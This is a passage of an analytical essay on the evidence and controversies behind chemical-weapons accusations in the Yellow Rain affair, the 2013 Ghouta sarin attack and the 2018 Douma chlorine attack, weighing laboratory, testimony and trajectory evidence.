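Supporters of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. Most of those samples had been stored for months, and a Navy researcher found that trichothecenes can disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But C-168-81 was seven months old when Minnesota tested it.

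Decay is a bigger problem for the blood samples. Army scientists who injected monkeys with T-2 found that its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning only for the first six hours. Hmong refugees usually reached Thailand weeks after an alleged attack, so rapid decay makes the positive results harder to explain.

Contamination could explain the positive results. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger quantities of the same toxins for years, and a trace on the equipment can produce a false positive. The Army and Porton Down found they needed new glassware for every analysis. Meselson and Robinson also cite an internal Army report from April 1987, which listed 24 positive results among 146 people the Army had identified as controls. The report concluded that the blood and urine results could not be used as evidence of toxin warfare.

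Some of the toxins may also have been present naturally. Haig had said they were not indigenous to the region, but Canadian scientists found them in the blood of 5 out of 270 people in Thailand who claimed no exposure. British scientists later found them in Thai food crops. Watson objected that the Canadians had sampled soldiers in Bangkok, who were poor controls for villagers without electricity because the soldiers ate refrigerated food, on which moulds can produce T-2.

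The autopsy is harder for the critics to dismiss, because laboratories at Minnesota and Rutgers both found high levels of trichothecenes in tissue from the same Khmer Rouge soldier. The toxins were most concentrated in his stomach and gut, which is consistent with eating mouldy food. American officials replied that he could have inhaled large particles and then swallowed them. The agreement between the two laboratories makes a simple error less likely, but it doesn't show how the toxins entered his body.

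### How the interviewers found their witnesses

By 1984 investigators had collected 217 interviews, 193 of them with Hmong. Nearly all the interviewees had come forward or been chosen because they said they knew of attacks, so the large number of interviews is weaker corroboration than it seems.

The Army team of 1979 let its Hmong interpreters choose whom it interviewed. They brought only people claiming to be eyewitnesses, so the team would not have heard from people in the same villages who had seen nothing. The team's questionnaire presupposed an incident. It began "How was your health prior to this incident?" and went on to ask where the person was when it happened. Many interpreters were refugees themselves, and both they and the witnesses generally knew what the Americans were looking for. Former officers of the Hmong army ran the two camps that produced nearly all the accounts from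 Laos. Some refugees also saw co-operation as a way to get asylum in the West.

Under these conditions, a witness can give a false account without lying. He may repeat what a cousin saw, or an interpreter may turn "we were attacked" into "I was attacked". Robinson and colleagues found that the early interviews often failed to separate first-hand observation from hearsay. Many of the accounts were therefore not independent, and counting each one separately exaggerates the evidence, as in the earlier example of three witnesses repeating one neighbour.

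The medical details were also less uniform than officials claimed. In his March 1982 report to Congress, Haig described a common set of symptoms that suggested trichothecenes. Only 2 of the first 60 people interviewed, and 5 of all 217, had reported the full set. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin counted bloody vomiting in 8 percent of the accounts and bloody diarrhoea in 10 percent. A real attack need not affect everyone in the same way, but investigators had largely assembled the set of symptoms that led Watson to trichothecenes by combining different people's accounts.

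In November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense departments arrived in Thailand, where it worked for at least two years. The team included a chemical officer, a military doctor and a diplomat. Unlike earlier interviewers, it questioned some witnesses again and looked for others who had been in the same place.

One man had said he saw chemical attacks on a village "with his own eyes" and watched six people die. When the team asked how he could have seen this while he was fighting in a distant part of the jungle, he said others had told him about it. A woman on record as a victim now denied ever experiencing chemical warfare. Another man described gassing when he was in a group, then denied it when an interviewer spoke to him alone. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, where officials said most of the attacks in Laos had occurred, said he had never seen one.

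The dates were unreliable too. Earlier interviewers had recorded the exact day of many attacks, and Haig's report stated that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every incident involving lethal agents. But three family groups who had lived ten metres apart gave dates for the same attack that differed by more than four months. The team explained that the Hmong kept track of time by seasons. The precise dates had probably come at least partly from the interviewers and interpreters.

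The team also looked into 36 newly reported attacks between December 1983 and June 1984, and found no medical evidence confirming any of them. Its doctors attributed symptoms to smoke inhalation, blast, heat and battle fatigue. In November 1985 the team reported that the information on yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible on which to base conclusions", but the US government did not publish this finding.

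The team did not rule out attacks. Its critics in Army intelligence argued that it had arrived too late, because the attacks had largely stopped by 1983. That may explain why the team could not confirm new reports, but not why witnesses changed their stories about earlier years. A better objection is that the published accounts give telling examples from telegrams but no count of how many re-interviewed witnesses stood by their original statements.

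### Pollen and bees

American laboratories tested the yellow spots for about three years without identifying their main component. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw pollen. Other laboratories confirmed this. By Meselson and Robinson's count, there were at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powders, and all consisted mainly of pollen.

US officials explained the pollen by saying the Soviets had added it to carry the toxins into people's lungs, and Watson called the mixture "very clever". But the dried spots showed no tendency to turn into inhalable dust.

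Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, gathered specialists in April 1983 to review the evidence. Joan Nowicke of the Smithsonian Institution had found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. A weapon made in batches in a Soviet factory should have been far more uniform. When the group telephoned Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, and described the spots, he said they were bee faeces. Later work showed that the grains were hollow, like those that honeybees have digested.

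Until March 1984, nobody knew whether wild Asian honeybees defecated together in showers large enough for people to mistake for a spray. That month, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched it happen near Chiang Mai. The shower lasted several minutes and left hundreds of thousands of spots over an acre. The bees were flying too high to see easily. The government team went to check the following month, and a shower fell on its doctor and Hmong interpreter. Hmong refugees who looked at bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison. In 1976, some villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had also mistaken bee droppings for spray from aircraft.

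This identifies the yellow material about as conclusively as is possible in such cases. It doesn't explain why people fell ill and died, what the red or green smoke was, or how toxins got into anyone's blood, if they did. Critics answer that refugees connected the spots with disease, battle wounds, marker smoke and tear gas, all of which were present, and that rumour and leading questions turned these associations into reports of chemical attacks.

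Meselson had also proposed that people were eating mouldy grain at the time of year when the bees were active. *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone* (Kucewicz, 1985), a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, reported that 13 pairs of food and bee-faeces samples Meselson had sent for testing from Thailand were all negative. This was valid evidence against the mouldy-food explanation, but it did not affect the pollen findings. The British discovery of trichothecenes in Thai crops two years later made the mouldy-food explanation possible again, but nobody has shown that mouldy food caused the illnesses.

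Reagan administration officials asked why bees would pick out villages that were resisting communist armies. The Jiangsu case is a partial answer, since there was no war there. American investigators also looked for yellow spots mainly among refugees from the war. A Thai bee specialist said that in years of work he had never noticed the droppings until the controversy arose, so people elsewhere could easily have overlooked them.

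The bee droppings alone don't show that nobody used chemical weapons, since a witness can misidentify the agent in a real attack. Meselson and Robinson argue that if such attacks had happened, the refugees, who carried out dozens of samples of bee droppings, should also have brought some trace of the poison or its container. Interviewees mentioned rockets in more than half of the 60 interviews in Haig's report, but nobody recovered a chemical one. This is a strong argument, although people fleeing a bombardment don't collect evidence systematically.

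### The case that an attack happened

*Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007) is the most thorough defence of the allegation. Rebecca Katz was also a State Department consultant at the time. She and Singer read 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents, interviewed 48 people and catalogued 766 alleged attacks. They concluded that somebody had used lethal chemical or toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but they could not identify the agents, their source or the intent behind their use.

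Katz and Singer divided the evidence into blocks, such as medical records and intelligence reports. They scored each block out of 10, combining its reliability with how strongly it supported each of three hypotheses. On average, a deliberate attack scored 7.64, a natural event 5.42 and fabrication 3. They tested the method on the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, and on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*, where it picked the right answer. (They presumably knew those answers already.)

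Katz and Singer acknowledge that their scores depend on judgements a critic would reject. They rated the detailed reports of attacks as strong support for an attack and no support for the alternatives, but leading interviews with frightened people could also have produced detailed reports. Several blocks of evidence, including the attack data, the Hmong interviews and the press reports, draw on the same refugees. The listed hypotheses omit laboratory error, which was one of the critics' main explanations for the toxins.

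Their best argument is that between 1979 and 1982 refugee reports agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 percent of the time. The strength of this argument depends on how often false reports would also have matched. One Hmong woman told the government team that planes flew over her village every two or three days. With a flight every third day, a date picked at random would match one a third of the time, and if investigators allowed a day's error either way, it would always match. Ordinary bombing would also have produced a match. Without an estimate of how often false reports would match, it is unclear whether 60 percent is high.

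Katz and Singer also point to the similarity of reports from three countries, including 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where nobody has observed bees behaving this way. They think a Soviet connection is the most plausible explanation. The Afghan reports are weak evidence, however, because Robert Gates said at his 1991 confirmation hearings for CIA director that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare there had been false.

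They trusted the interviews from before 1983 more than the later ones, because by 1983 refugees knew the benefits of being a victim. This is a good reason to doubt new claims but a poor reason to doubt refugees who withdrew earlier ones, since they gave up any benefit by doing so.

Katz and Singer report 26 laboratory positives among 146 alleged victims and none among controls. Meselson and Robinson report 24 positives among 146 controls. The shared total of 146 may be a coincidence, or somebody may have mislabelled one group as the other. The samples no longer exist, so nobody can retest them. At Katz and Singer's lower rate of positives, Porton's run of 20 negatives would have had about a 2 percent chance of occurring, which is unlikely but far from impossible.

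Even if Katz and Singer are right, they have not vindicated Haig, who named both the poison and the supplier. Katz had made a more modest claim in an email to Meselson, writing that some chemical or biological event had occurred "even if not T2" (Katz 2006, in *BW Attribution Project*). The evidence for such an event is weak, but the evidence against it is incomplete. Neither side disputes that armies in the region used tear gas.

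### When to accuse

The Reagan administration repeated the charge in its 1987 report to Congress, and Tucker found in 2001 that the United States had still not withdrawn it. He thought the burden of proof now lay with those who said secret intelligence supported the charge. Several of the original analysts told him they stood by their conclusion.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the decision to go public. He told Tucker that waiting for certainty would have endangered thousands of people, and that rigid standards of proof would let future violators go unpunished. *Weapons of war or ravages of nature?* (1992), a commentary in *Politics and the Life Sciences*, described the same dilemma in statistical terms: an investigator cannot minimise missed violations and false accusations at the same time.

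Tucker proposed matching the standard of proof to the purpose. The balance of probabilities may be enough to express concern or ask for an inspection, but a government that wants others to impose sanctions should come close to the criminal standard. He added that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of good methods, not from careless ones.

This answers most of Feith's argument. The Carter administration had protested and published the refugees' stories without naming a toxin, and the UN had already agreed to investigate. Haig could have kept up that pressure while a second laboratory tested the leaf. But the delay might have been long, because the Army had no method it trusted until October 1982, thirteen months after the speech.

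Tucker also wanted governments to agree on forensic procedures in advance and to assign investigations to people with no political stake in the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention later provided such procedures, but they do not bind a government acting on its own intelligence. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum that it said had made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The chemical evidence it disclosed was a single soil sample, without control samples or confirmation by a laboratory in a neutral country.

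## Ghouta, 2013: an intelligence verdict before the laboratory results

Fifteen years after the Khartoum strike, the United States again prepared to fire missiles over a chemical weapons charge. Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets hit opposition-held suburbs in the Ghouta, the belt of towns and farmland around Damascus. Hundreds of people died, many with no visible injuries. The main dates were these:

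- **18 August:** A UN team led by Åke Sellström, a Swedish chemical weapons expert, arrived in Damascus to look into earlier allegations.
- **21 August:** The rockets struck Zamalka and Ein Tarma, east of the city, and Moadamiya, to the southwest.
- **25 and 27 August:** Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the prime minister, met to agree its findings.
- **26 to 29 August:** The UN team visited the three suburbs.
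- **29 August:** The British government published the JIC's findings and lost a vote in the House of Commons.
- **30 August:** The White House published its own assessment.
- **14 September:** The United States and Russia agreed a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **16 September:** The UN published the team's report, with laboratory results.

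### What the White House published

American officials set out their case in the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), a short summary with a map. They had "high confidence" that the Syrian government had carried out the attack, using a nerve agent they did not identify. Congress and allied governments received a classified version.

| Evidence | What officials disclosed | What they left out |
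|---|---|---|
| Videos | 100 videos showing at least 12 locations | Little, since most were public |
| Medical reports | About 3,600 patients at three hospitals in under three hours | The name of the aid organisation that supplied the figure |
| Satellites | Rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first online reports | Launch coordinates, images, number of launches |
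| Intelligence on preparations | Chemical weapons personnel near a mixing site at Adra from 18 to 21 August, and a unit preparing gas masks | Sources, documents, images |
| Intercepts | A senior official confirmed that the government had used chemical weapons and worried about what the inspectors would find | The official's name, the transcript |

Outsiders could check much of the evidence that a chemical attack had happened. Médecins Sans Frontières, for instance, had already published the hospital figure. But nearly all the evidence about who did it stayed secret, and readers had to trust that officials had understood the intercept correctly and described it fairly.

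A satellite can detect a rocket launch but not what the warhead contains. Government forces often shelled these suburbs, so launches from their territory would be unsurprising on any night. The launches are strong evidence only if their times and places match the sarin impacts, and outsiders could not check this without the missing coordinates.

Officials described high confidence as the strongest position they could take "short of confirmation". Secretary of State John Kerry went further, telling senators on 3 September that the US government knew these things "beyond the reasonable doubt", the criminal standard. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper had apparently been more careful in private. According to a 2016 article in *The Atlantic*, cited in *The French Intelligence Report of April 26 2017 Contradicts Allegations* (2017), he told President Obama that the case against the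 Syrian government was not a "slam dunk".

The White House also gave a preliminary count of 1,429 dead, about four times the British minimum of 350, without explaining how it had reached the number. Sellström later told the Carnegie Endowment, in *Searching for the Smoking Gun* (2014), that hundreds of deaths would not surprise him, but he thought local clinics could not possibly have treated as many patients as some opposition sources claimed. The death toll is little help in identifying who fired the rockets, but the exact figure made the American evidence look more precise than it was.

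### "Highly likely" and the House of Commons

The British case, in the Joint Intelligence Committee's *Syria* (2013), relied mainly on ruling out the opposition. The committee judged that a chemical attack had taken place, that no opposition group could have carried one out on this scale, and that the government had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before. It described the intelligence directly implicating the government as "limited but growing".

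Attribution by elimination depends on good reasons for ruling out the other suspects. The committee said it had tested with outside experts whether the opposition could have been responsible, but it published neither that work nor the evidence for the 14 earlier attacks. If analysts had blamed the government for those attacks partly because they thought nobody else had sarin, the precedents added little independent support. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* similarly criticised the reliance on precedent, and noted the lack of scientific evidence.

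The committee acknowledged that it could see no obvious reason for the government to launch a larger attack while UN inspectors were in the city. It had high confidence in its judgements except on motive.

The two governments were probably about equally sure, although the British "highly likely" sounds weaker than the American "high confidence". The first phrase is a probability and the second is a confidence rating. The JIC used both, while the Americans gave a probability only for the rival theory, calling an opposition attack "highly unlikely". On the scale that British analysts have since adopted, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent. That fits oddly with the JIC's statement that there were "no plausible alternative scenarios", which suggests something closer to certainty.

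Prime Minister David Cameron published the letter just before the Commons debate on 29 August. He told MPs that nobody could be 100 percent certain who was responsible and that they had to make a judgement. Labour, the main opposition party, proposed an amendment demanding "compelling evidence" of the Syrian government's guilt. MPs rejected it by 332 votes to 220, then defeated the government's motion by 285 to 272, although the motion promised a second vote before any British military action.

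Many of those MPs remembered 2003, when Britain joined the invasion of Iraq over chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had damaged public trust, and Kerry promised the next day that "we will not repeat that moment". The Iraq claims concerned hidden stockpiles, so the public had almost nothing to check, whereas in Ghouta it could see the victims. The secret evidence on Ghouta mattered mainly for identifying the attacker, but the case for bombing Syria depended on that identification.

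Obama asked Congress on 31 August to authorise a strike. He put the request on hold when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Congress never voted on it.

### What the inspectors could establish

The UN team had only seven and a half hours in the suburbs, during temporary ceasefires, and a sniper fired on its convoy on the first day. The team collected 30 environmental samples and blood from 34 survivors, and interviewed more than 50 survivors and medical workers (United Nations, 2013). Two laboratories tested the blood. One found signs of sarin in 29 of the 34 samples and the other in 31.

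At least one of the two laboratories found sarin in all 17 environmental samples from the eastern suburbs. Neither found it in any of the 13 from Moadamiya, although five of those contained breakdown products or by-products of sarin. The blood evidence from Moadamiya was much stronger, with 14 of 15 people testing positive in one laboratory and all 15 in the other. Together these results make it very likely that sarin was used in Moadamiya too, but the chemical evidence linking it to a particular rocket is weaker than in the east.

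Local doctors chose which survivors the team saw, using the team's checklist and favouring people with serious symptoms. The share who tested positive therefore can't be used to estimate how many people in the suburbs were poisoned. The selection doesn't weaken the sarin finding much, though, because the doctors could not easily have put sarin in the patients' blood.

The team had no mandate to name the attacker. At the United Nations' *Press Conference on Mission to Investigate Alleged Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2013), Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, described the task as finding out "whether, not who". She said that member states could order a separate inquiry into responsibility. She and the other panelists, including Sellström, stressed that naming the attacker would take more effort and resources. Sellström later told the Carnegie Endowment that the available evidence did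 not show who was responsible or rule out any party. His team had been unable to compare the sarin with Syria's official stocks.

Hexamine, which appeared in many of the samples, was one possible chemical clue. Syria had declared about 80 tons of it as part of its weapons programme, and it can stabilise sarin. But hexamine is also used in explosives, which Sellström said others had suggested as its source.

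### Two lines on a map

An appendix to the UN report did contain evidence about the attacker. The inspectors had worked out the direction from which two of the rockets came. In Moadamiya they drew a line from the crater back through a hole the rocket had torn in foliage above a wall, which gave a bearing of 35 degrees, roughly northeast. In Ein Tarma the rocket's shaft was still stuck in soft ground, pointing back to 285 degrees, slightly north of west.

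Human Rights Watch (2013) extended both lines on a map and found that they crossed at a base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, 9.5 km from the Moadamiya crater and 9.6 km from the one in Ein Tarma. Lines with those bearings meet at 110 degrees, so at those lengths the two impact sites should be about 15.6 km apart, close to the 16 km that Human Rights Watch gave. *U.N. Data on Gas Attack Point to Assad's Top Forces* (The New York Times, 2013) independently traced the lines to the mountain where the base stands.

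A bearing gives only a direction, so each rocket could have come from any point along its line that was within its range. The point where the two lines cross is the launch site only if both rockets came from the same place. They may not have, since they were different types of rocket aimed at opposite sides of the city. Any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, and government-held Damascus had so many military sites that the crossing point could be near one by chance.

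The Moadamiya bearing was also less certain than it looked. The inspectors thought the rocket had hit the corner of a building, which could have deflected it, before it went through the foliage. An error of ten degrees moves the line by almost 1.7 km over a distance of 9.5 km. The newspaper noted that, allowing for error, at least one path could also lead back to an air base at Mezzeh.

Range was the bigger problem. The Moadamiya rocket appeared to be a 140 mm M14, which can fly between 3.8 and 9.8 km, so it could barely have reached its target from the base. Nobody had published a range for the 330 mm rocket that hit Ein Tarma. Human Rights Watch assumed it could cover the 9.6 km from the base because most rocket systems can fly that far.

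Human Rights Watch called the result "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. Its emergencies director, Peter Bouckaert, went further in the Portland Press Herald, calling it "clear and convincing evidence" if the UN had the trajectories right. But correct trajectories would not have been enough, because the argument also depended on the rockets' range.

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, estimated the missing range from photographs, videos and published measurements. They assumed that the rocket used the motor of the Grad, a common 122 mm artillery rocket. The standard Grad they had in mind flies about 20 km. But the Syrian weapon had a blunt warhead about 36 cm wide on a body about 12 cm wide, which gave it roughly nine times the Grad's frontal area. Air resistance would therefore have slowed it very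 quickly.

Lloyd and Postol first estimated the rocket's maximum range at about 3 km, according to Chivers (2014), in *New Study Refines View of Sarin Attack in Syria*. In *Possible Implications of Faulty US Technical Intelligence* (2014), they reduced it to about 2 km and argued that a lighter payload would barely change the result. They had never handled one of the rockets, and no public image showed the motor. However, Sellström had also estimated 2 km when a reporter asked him in December 2013, though he cautioned that the rocket's weight and contents were unclear (Lee, 2013).

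With a range of 2 km, the Ein Tarma rocket would have fallen more than 7 km short if fired from the Republican Guard base. Even the 3 km estimate rules the base out. The Moadamiya rocket could still have come from there, but a single flight path isn't enough to identify a particular base.

Lloyd and Postol measured the White House's map and found that the edge of the government-controlled area was 5.5 to 6 km from Zamalka. If the map and the short range were both right, the eastern rockets could not have come from government territory. An American intelligence official had already told The New York Times that satellite data supported the trajectory analysis for one strike but were less clear for the other.

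Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who studied videos of the war, had thought the earlier 3 km estimate supported the case against the government. He told Chivers that a range beyond 2.5 km would put the launch sites between Jobar and Qaboun, where government forces had been active for months. If so, a short range doesn't mean the rockets came from opposition territory, although rockets with a 2 km range would have fallen slightly short from that area. The area also fits poorly with the UN's bearing of 285 degrees, which is nearly due west, because the area was north and northwest of the impacts. Accurate launch coordinates from the American satellites could have resolved most of this dispute.

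### The case without the crossing point

Without the crossing point, the evidence against a particular brigade was gone, but much of the case against the government remained. As far as Human Rights Watch knew, only government forces had either type of rocket. The attackers had hit two areas 16 km apart on the same night with two different weapons and a large amount of sarin. The UN team calculated that each 330 mm warhead could hold about 56 litres, so ten full ones would have needed about 560 litres. The government had a sarin stockpile, trained crews and an offensive under way in these suburbs. Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) records that heavy conventional bombardment of eastern Ghouta soon followed the chemical strikes.

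Lloyd and Postol disputed one part of this, arguing that anyone with a modest machine shop could have built the 330 mm rocket. They may be right about the rocket, but making hundreds of litres of sarin is much harder.

The five-day wait before inspectors reached the sites is weaker evidence. Sellström called the delay "suggestive" but offered innocent explanations, including security risks and reluctance to interrupt the siege.

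Syria and Russia blamed the opposition. They could point to a motive, since Obama had said in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and an attack might lead American bombers to intervene on the rebels' side. The American journalist Seymour Hersh gave this theory its best-known support in *Whose sarin*, in the London Review of Books. He wrote that US intelligence knew the Syrian army was not the only party with access to sarin, and that Obama had left this out.

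If Hersh was right, the two governments had dismissed the opposition's capabilities too confidently. But access to some sarin would not by itself have enabled the opposition to fill and fire a barrage of large rockets. The opposition would also have needed to acquire or copy two weapons associated with the army and use them on its own supporters. Sellström repeatedly asked Syrian officials how their enemies could have obtained the chemicals. He told an interviewer, quoted by EA WorldView, that the officials had "quite poor theories", such as smuggling through Turkey and laboratories in Iraq.

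The best argument against government responsibility is the doubt about motive, since a large sarin attack with UN inspectors nearby would have been reckless. But if the JIC was right about the earlier attacks, Syrian commanders had used chemical weapons at least 14 times without being punished, and may have expected to go unpunished again. The public evidence alone makes government responsibility much more likely than opposition responsibility, though Kerry's claim of proof beyond reasonable doubt also depended on the secret evidence.

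Later chemical work strengthened the case. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported in early 2014 that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. In January 2018 Reuters, citing diplomats and scientists, reported that laboratories working for the OPCW had found chemical markers linking the Ghouta samples to material Syria had handed over for destruction. The OPCW did not publish that comparison, so outside chemists could not check it.

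## Douma, 2018: a verdict without samples, and the dispute that followed

Douma lies about 10 km northeast of Damascus, in the belt of suburbs that sarin rockets hit in 2013. By April 2018 it was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. Surrender talks between the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam and Russia broke down on 6 April, and air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, reports of a gas attack spread, followed by videos of bodies in an apartment building, many with foam around their mouths. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning.

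### From symptoms to the Syrian army

France published its *National assessment* (2018) on 14 April, the day it bombed Syria with the United States and Britain. The assessment acknowledged that French laboratories had not analysed any samples. Its argument had three steps and relied on testimony, images and intelligence.

They first concluded with high confidence that most of the images were recent and genuine. One reason was that the images had spread spontaneously across social networks, but fakes spread that way too.

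Next the officials listed the symptoms: suffocation, heavy secretions from the mouth and nose, bluish skin, and burns to the skin and eyes. Nobody in the images seemed to have died of wounds. The officials thought this fitted several very different poisons: nerve agents, hydrogen cyanide, or choking agents such as chlorine. The reported smell of chlorine, the green smoke and the doctors' use of drugs that open the airways made a choking agent more likely.

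The last step was to identify who had used the agent. French intelligence indicated that Syrian officers had coordinated what looked like the use of chlorine. The army had a motive, since gas drives fighters out of shelters and frightens civilians into giving up, and the JIM had already blamed it for three chlorine attacks. The officials had no information that rebels in Ghouta possessed chemical weapons or had tried to get them. They concluded that a chemical attack had occurred "beyond possible doubt" and that only the Syrian armed forces could plausibly have carried it out.

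Ruling out the rebels was harder here than in the 2013 case, where the attacker needed hundreds of litres of sarin. Any side in the war could get chlorine, so evidence of how it was delivered mattered more. The French text mentions neither a helicopter nor a gas cylinder, but the White House's *United States Government Assessment of the Assad Regime's Chemical Weapons Use* cites images of two chlorine bombs and witnesses who saw an Mi-8 helicopter from the nearby Dumayr airbase circling over the town.

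The two governments described their intelligence on Syrian officers in almost the same words, so the second assessment may not be independent of the first on this point.

Both governments also argued that the rebels could not have faked so much material. The number of separate people who would have had to take part is a better argument against a hoax than the amount of material, because other people can share one staged scene in thousands of posts.

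Later investigations by the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) and its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) confirmed much of this, but not all:

| Question | French government | White House | FFM (2019) and IIT (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Choking agent, nerve agent or cyanide; intelligence pointed to chlorine | Chlorine, possibly sarin as well | Chlorine; no sign of a nerve agent |
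| How many died? | More than 40, according to several sources | Dozens | 43, all named |
| How did it arrive? | Not stated | Bombs dropped from helicopters | Two cylinders dropped from at least one helicopter |
| Who did it? | Syrian armed forces | Syrian government | Syrian air force, under the elite Tiger Forces |

The suggestion that sarin was used was the clearest mistake. American officials inferred it from reports of convulsions and pinpoint pupils, and from the number of casualties. None of the medical staff the FFM interviewed had seen pinpoint pupils, and one described four patients with dilated pupils, although one video did show a girl with constricted pupils. Laboratories found no nerve agents or their breakdown products in the environmental samples they tested or in survivors' blood plasma.

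The eye burns on the French list are doubtful too. The FFM's experts thought the victims' cloudy corneas could be chemical injuries or an ordinary change after death, and the bodies were filmed inside the building 13 to 16 hours after the attack.

### Bombs before inspectors

The strikes hit a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs in the early hours of 14 April. Prime Minister Theresa May did not seek approval from the House of Commons first, whereas David Cameron had in 2013. The FFM team entered Syria the same day.

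The best argument for not waiting is that no international body could have named the attacker in time, since the JIM had closed and the IIT did not yet exist. The three governments would have had to wait until 22 May 2018 for the FFM's first laboratory results and until January 2023 for an official finding of responsibility.

That argument does not explain why the strikes had to happen that week. Jaysh al-Islam had already given up Douma, so bombing could no longer protect the people there. It might have deterred attacks elsewhere, but it could have done that some weeks later. Laboratory results could then have corrected the claim about sarin before the governments acted on it.

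Russian officers reached the site before the inspectors did. Russian media showed General Alexander Zorin in the apartment building on 9 April, and the Russian military announced that day that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons. Russian military police were patrolling the town by 12 April. The inspectors first entered the building on 21 April, two weeks after the attack, and reached the second site on 25 April.

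American and British officials accused Russia and Syria of holding the inspectors back, and the American envoy to the OPCW worried that Russians had tampered with the site. Russia denied it. Syrian and Russian representatives blamed the delay on mines, explosives and rebel fighters still hiding in the town.

The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) records that the UN's security department shared this assessment. When the department's staff went to assess the first two sites on 18 April, they met a hostile crowd, gunfire and a grenade explosion. Two people reportedly died.

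The danger was evidently real, but it doesn't rule out obstruction. Russian officers had managed to visit the building nine days earlier. During the inspectors' visit, Syrian officials would not open some locked apartments there, saying they had no authority to. The delay is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

Witnesses told the FFM that nobody had secured the building and that many people had reached the cylinder on the roof, which weakened the chain of custody. Either side could have moved things, but if anyone tried to remove the traces of chlorine, they did not succeed.

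### What the Fact-Finding Mission established

The inspectors interviewed 39 people, 13 of them in Damascus. They brought back 129 samples, of which they sent 44 for analysis.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the laboratories looked for compounds it leaves behind. Two wood samples contained bornyl chloride, which forms when a compound in conifer resin reacts with hydrogen chloride, a decomposition product of chlorine. All the wood samples contained trichlorophenol, which both chlorine gas and household bleach can produce from substances in wood. The inspectors saw no signs of bleach at either site. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and said it was likely chlorine gas. They called it only "possible" that the gas came from the two yellow cylinders.

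The most useful samples would have come from the dead, but they were buried before the inspectors arrived. The OPCW raised the possibility of exhumation with Syria, which replied with a list of conditions. The organisation then dropped the idea, citing the time that had passed. Without autopsies, the inspectors could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical.

The hospital staff contradicted one another. Some described patients choking on smoke and dust, and said a stranger had caused a panic by shouting "Chemical! Chemical!" Others described patients foaming at the mouth and a strong smell on their clothes. According to the second group, only three of the dead reached the hospital that night, and the other 40 arrived in the morning. So a doctor who treated smoke victims that evening could be telling the truth without casting doubt on the deaths in the apartment building.

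Fear also affected the testimony. The IIT later received reliable reports that medical workers had faced threats and coercion, but it did not use these reports to decide who was responsible. In January 2025, after President Assad fell, medical workers from the hospital told the news agency AFP that Syrian security officials had pressured them to deny the attack.

Russia rejected the FFM's findings and insisted that Syrian rescue workers had staged everything, as The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019) reported. Outside critics complained in the *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* that the inspectors had considered no competing explanation and merged all the testimony into one account. The first complaint goes too far, because the inspectors discussed bleach, other gases and pesticides. The second is partly right. The inspectors reported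 both versions of events at the hospital, but did not show which accounts came from Damascus, where witnesses had most reason to fear the government.

### Dropped or placed

More damaging criticism came from inside the OPCW. Two former inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, disputed the findings, and their leaks caused a controversy, according to the Bangkok Post (2023). Henderson had helped the team in Syria, and Whelan, a chemist, had worked on the first draft of its report.

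Henderson wrote an engineering assessment in February 2019, and it leaked that May. He compared whether each cylinder had fallen from an aircraft or someone had carried it there. He thought the damage to the cylinders and roofs did not fit a fall well, and concluded that people had more probably placed both cylinders by hand.

The experts the FFM consulted had reached a different conclusion. In their models, the cylinder on the roof could have made the hole beneath it. At the second building, a cylinder could have come through the ceiling, hit the floor at low speed and bounced to where the inspectors found it.

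These models show that a fall could have caused the damage, but they don't rule out other causes. For instance, a shell might have made the hole earlier, and someone could then have put a cylinder next to it. Henderson was right to compare the explanations directly, whether or not his answer was correct.

The IIT made that comparison in its own investigation. According to OPCW (2023), the team used ballistics experts who were new to the case, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and paid two institutions to run drop trials. It also considered older shell holes, a drop from a neighbouring building and a launch from the ground. It concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40.

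This was a far larger effort than Henderson's, but nobody can now check it against the cylinders. Syria told the OPCW in May 2018 that it was storing them in a "secure location" for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that they had been destroyed, and it never shared the investigation's results. Syria was responsible for keeping the evidence, so the loss should count against Syria more than against its accusers.

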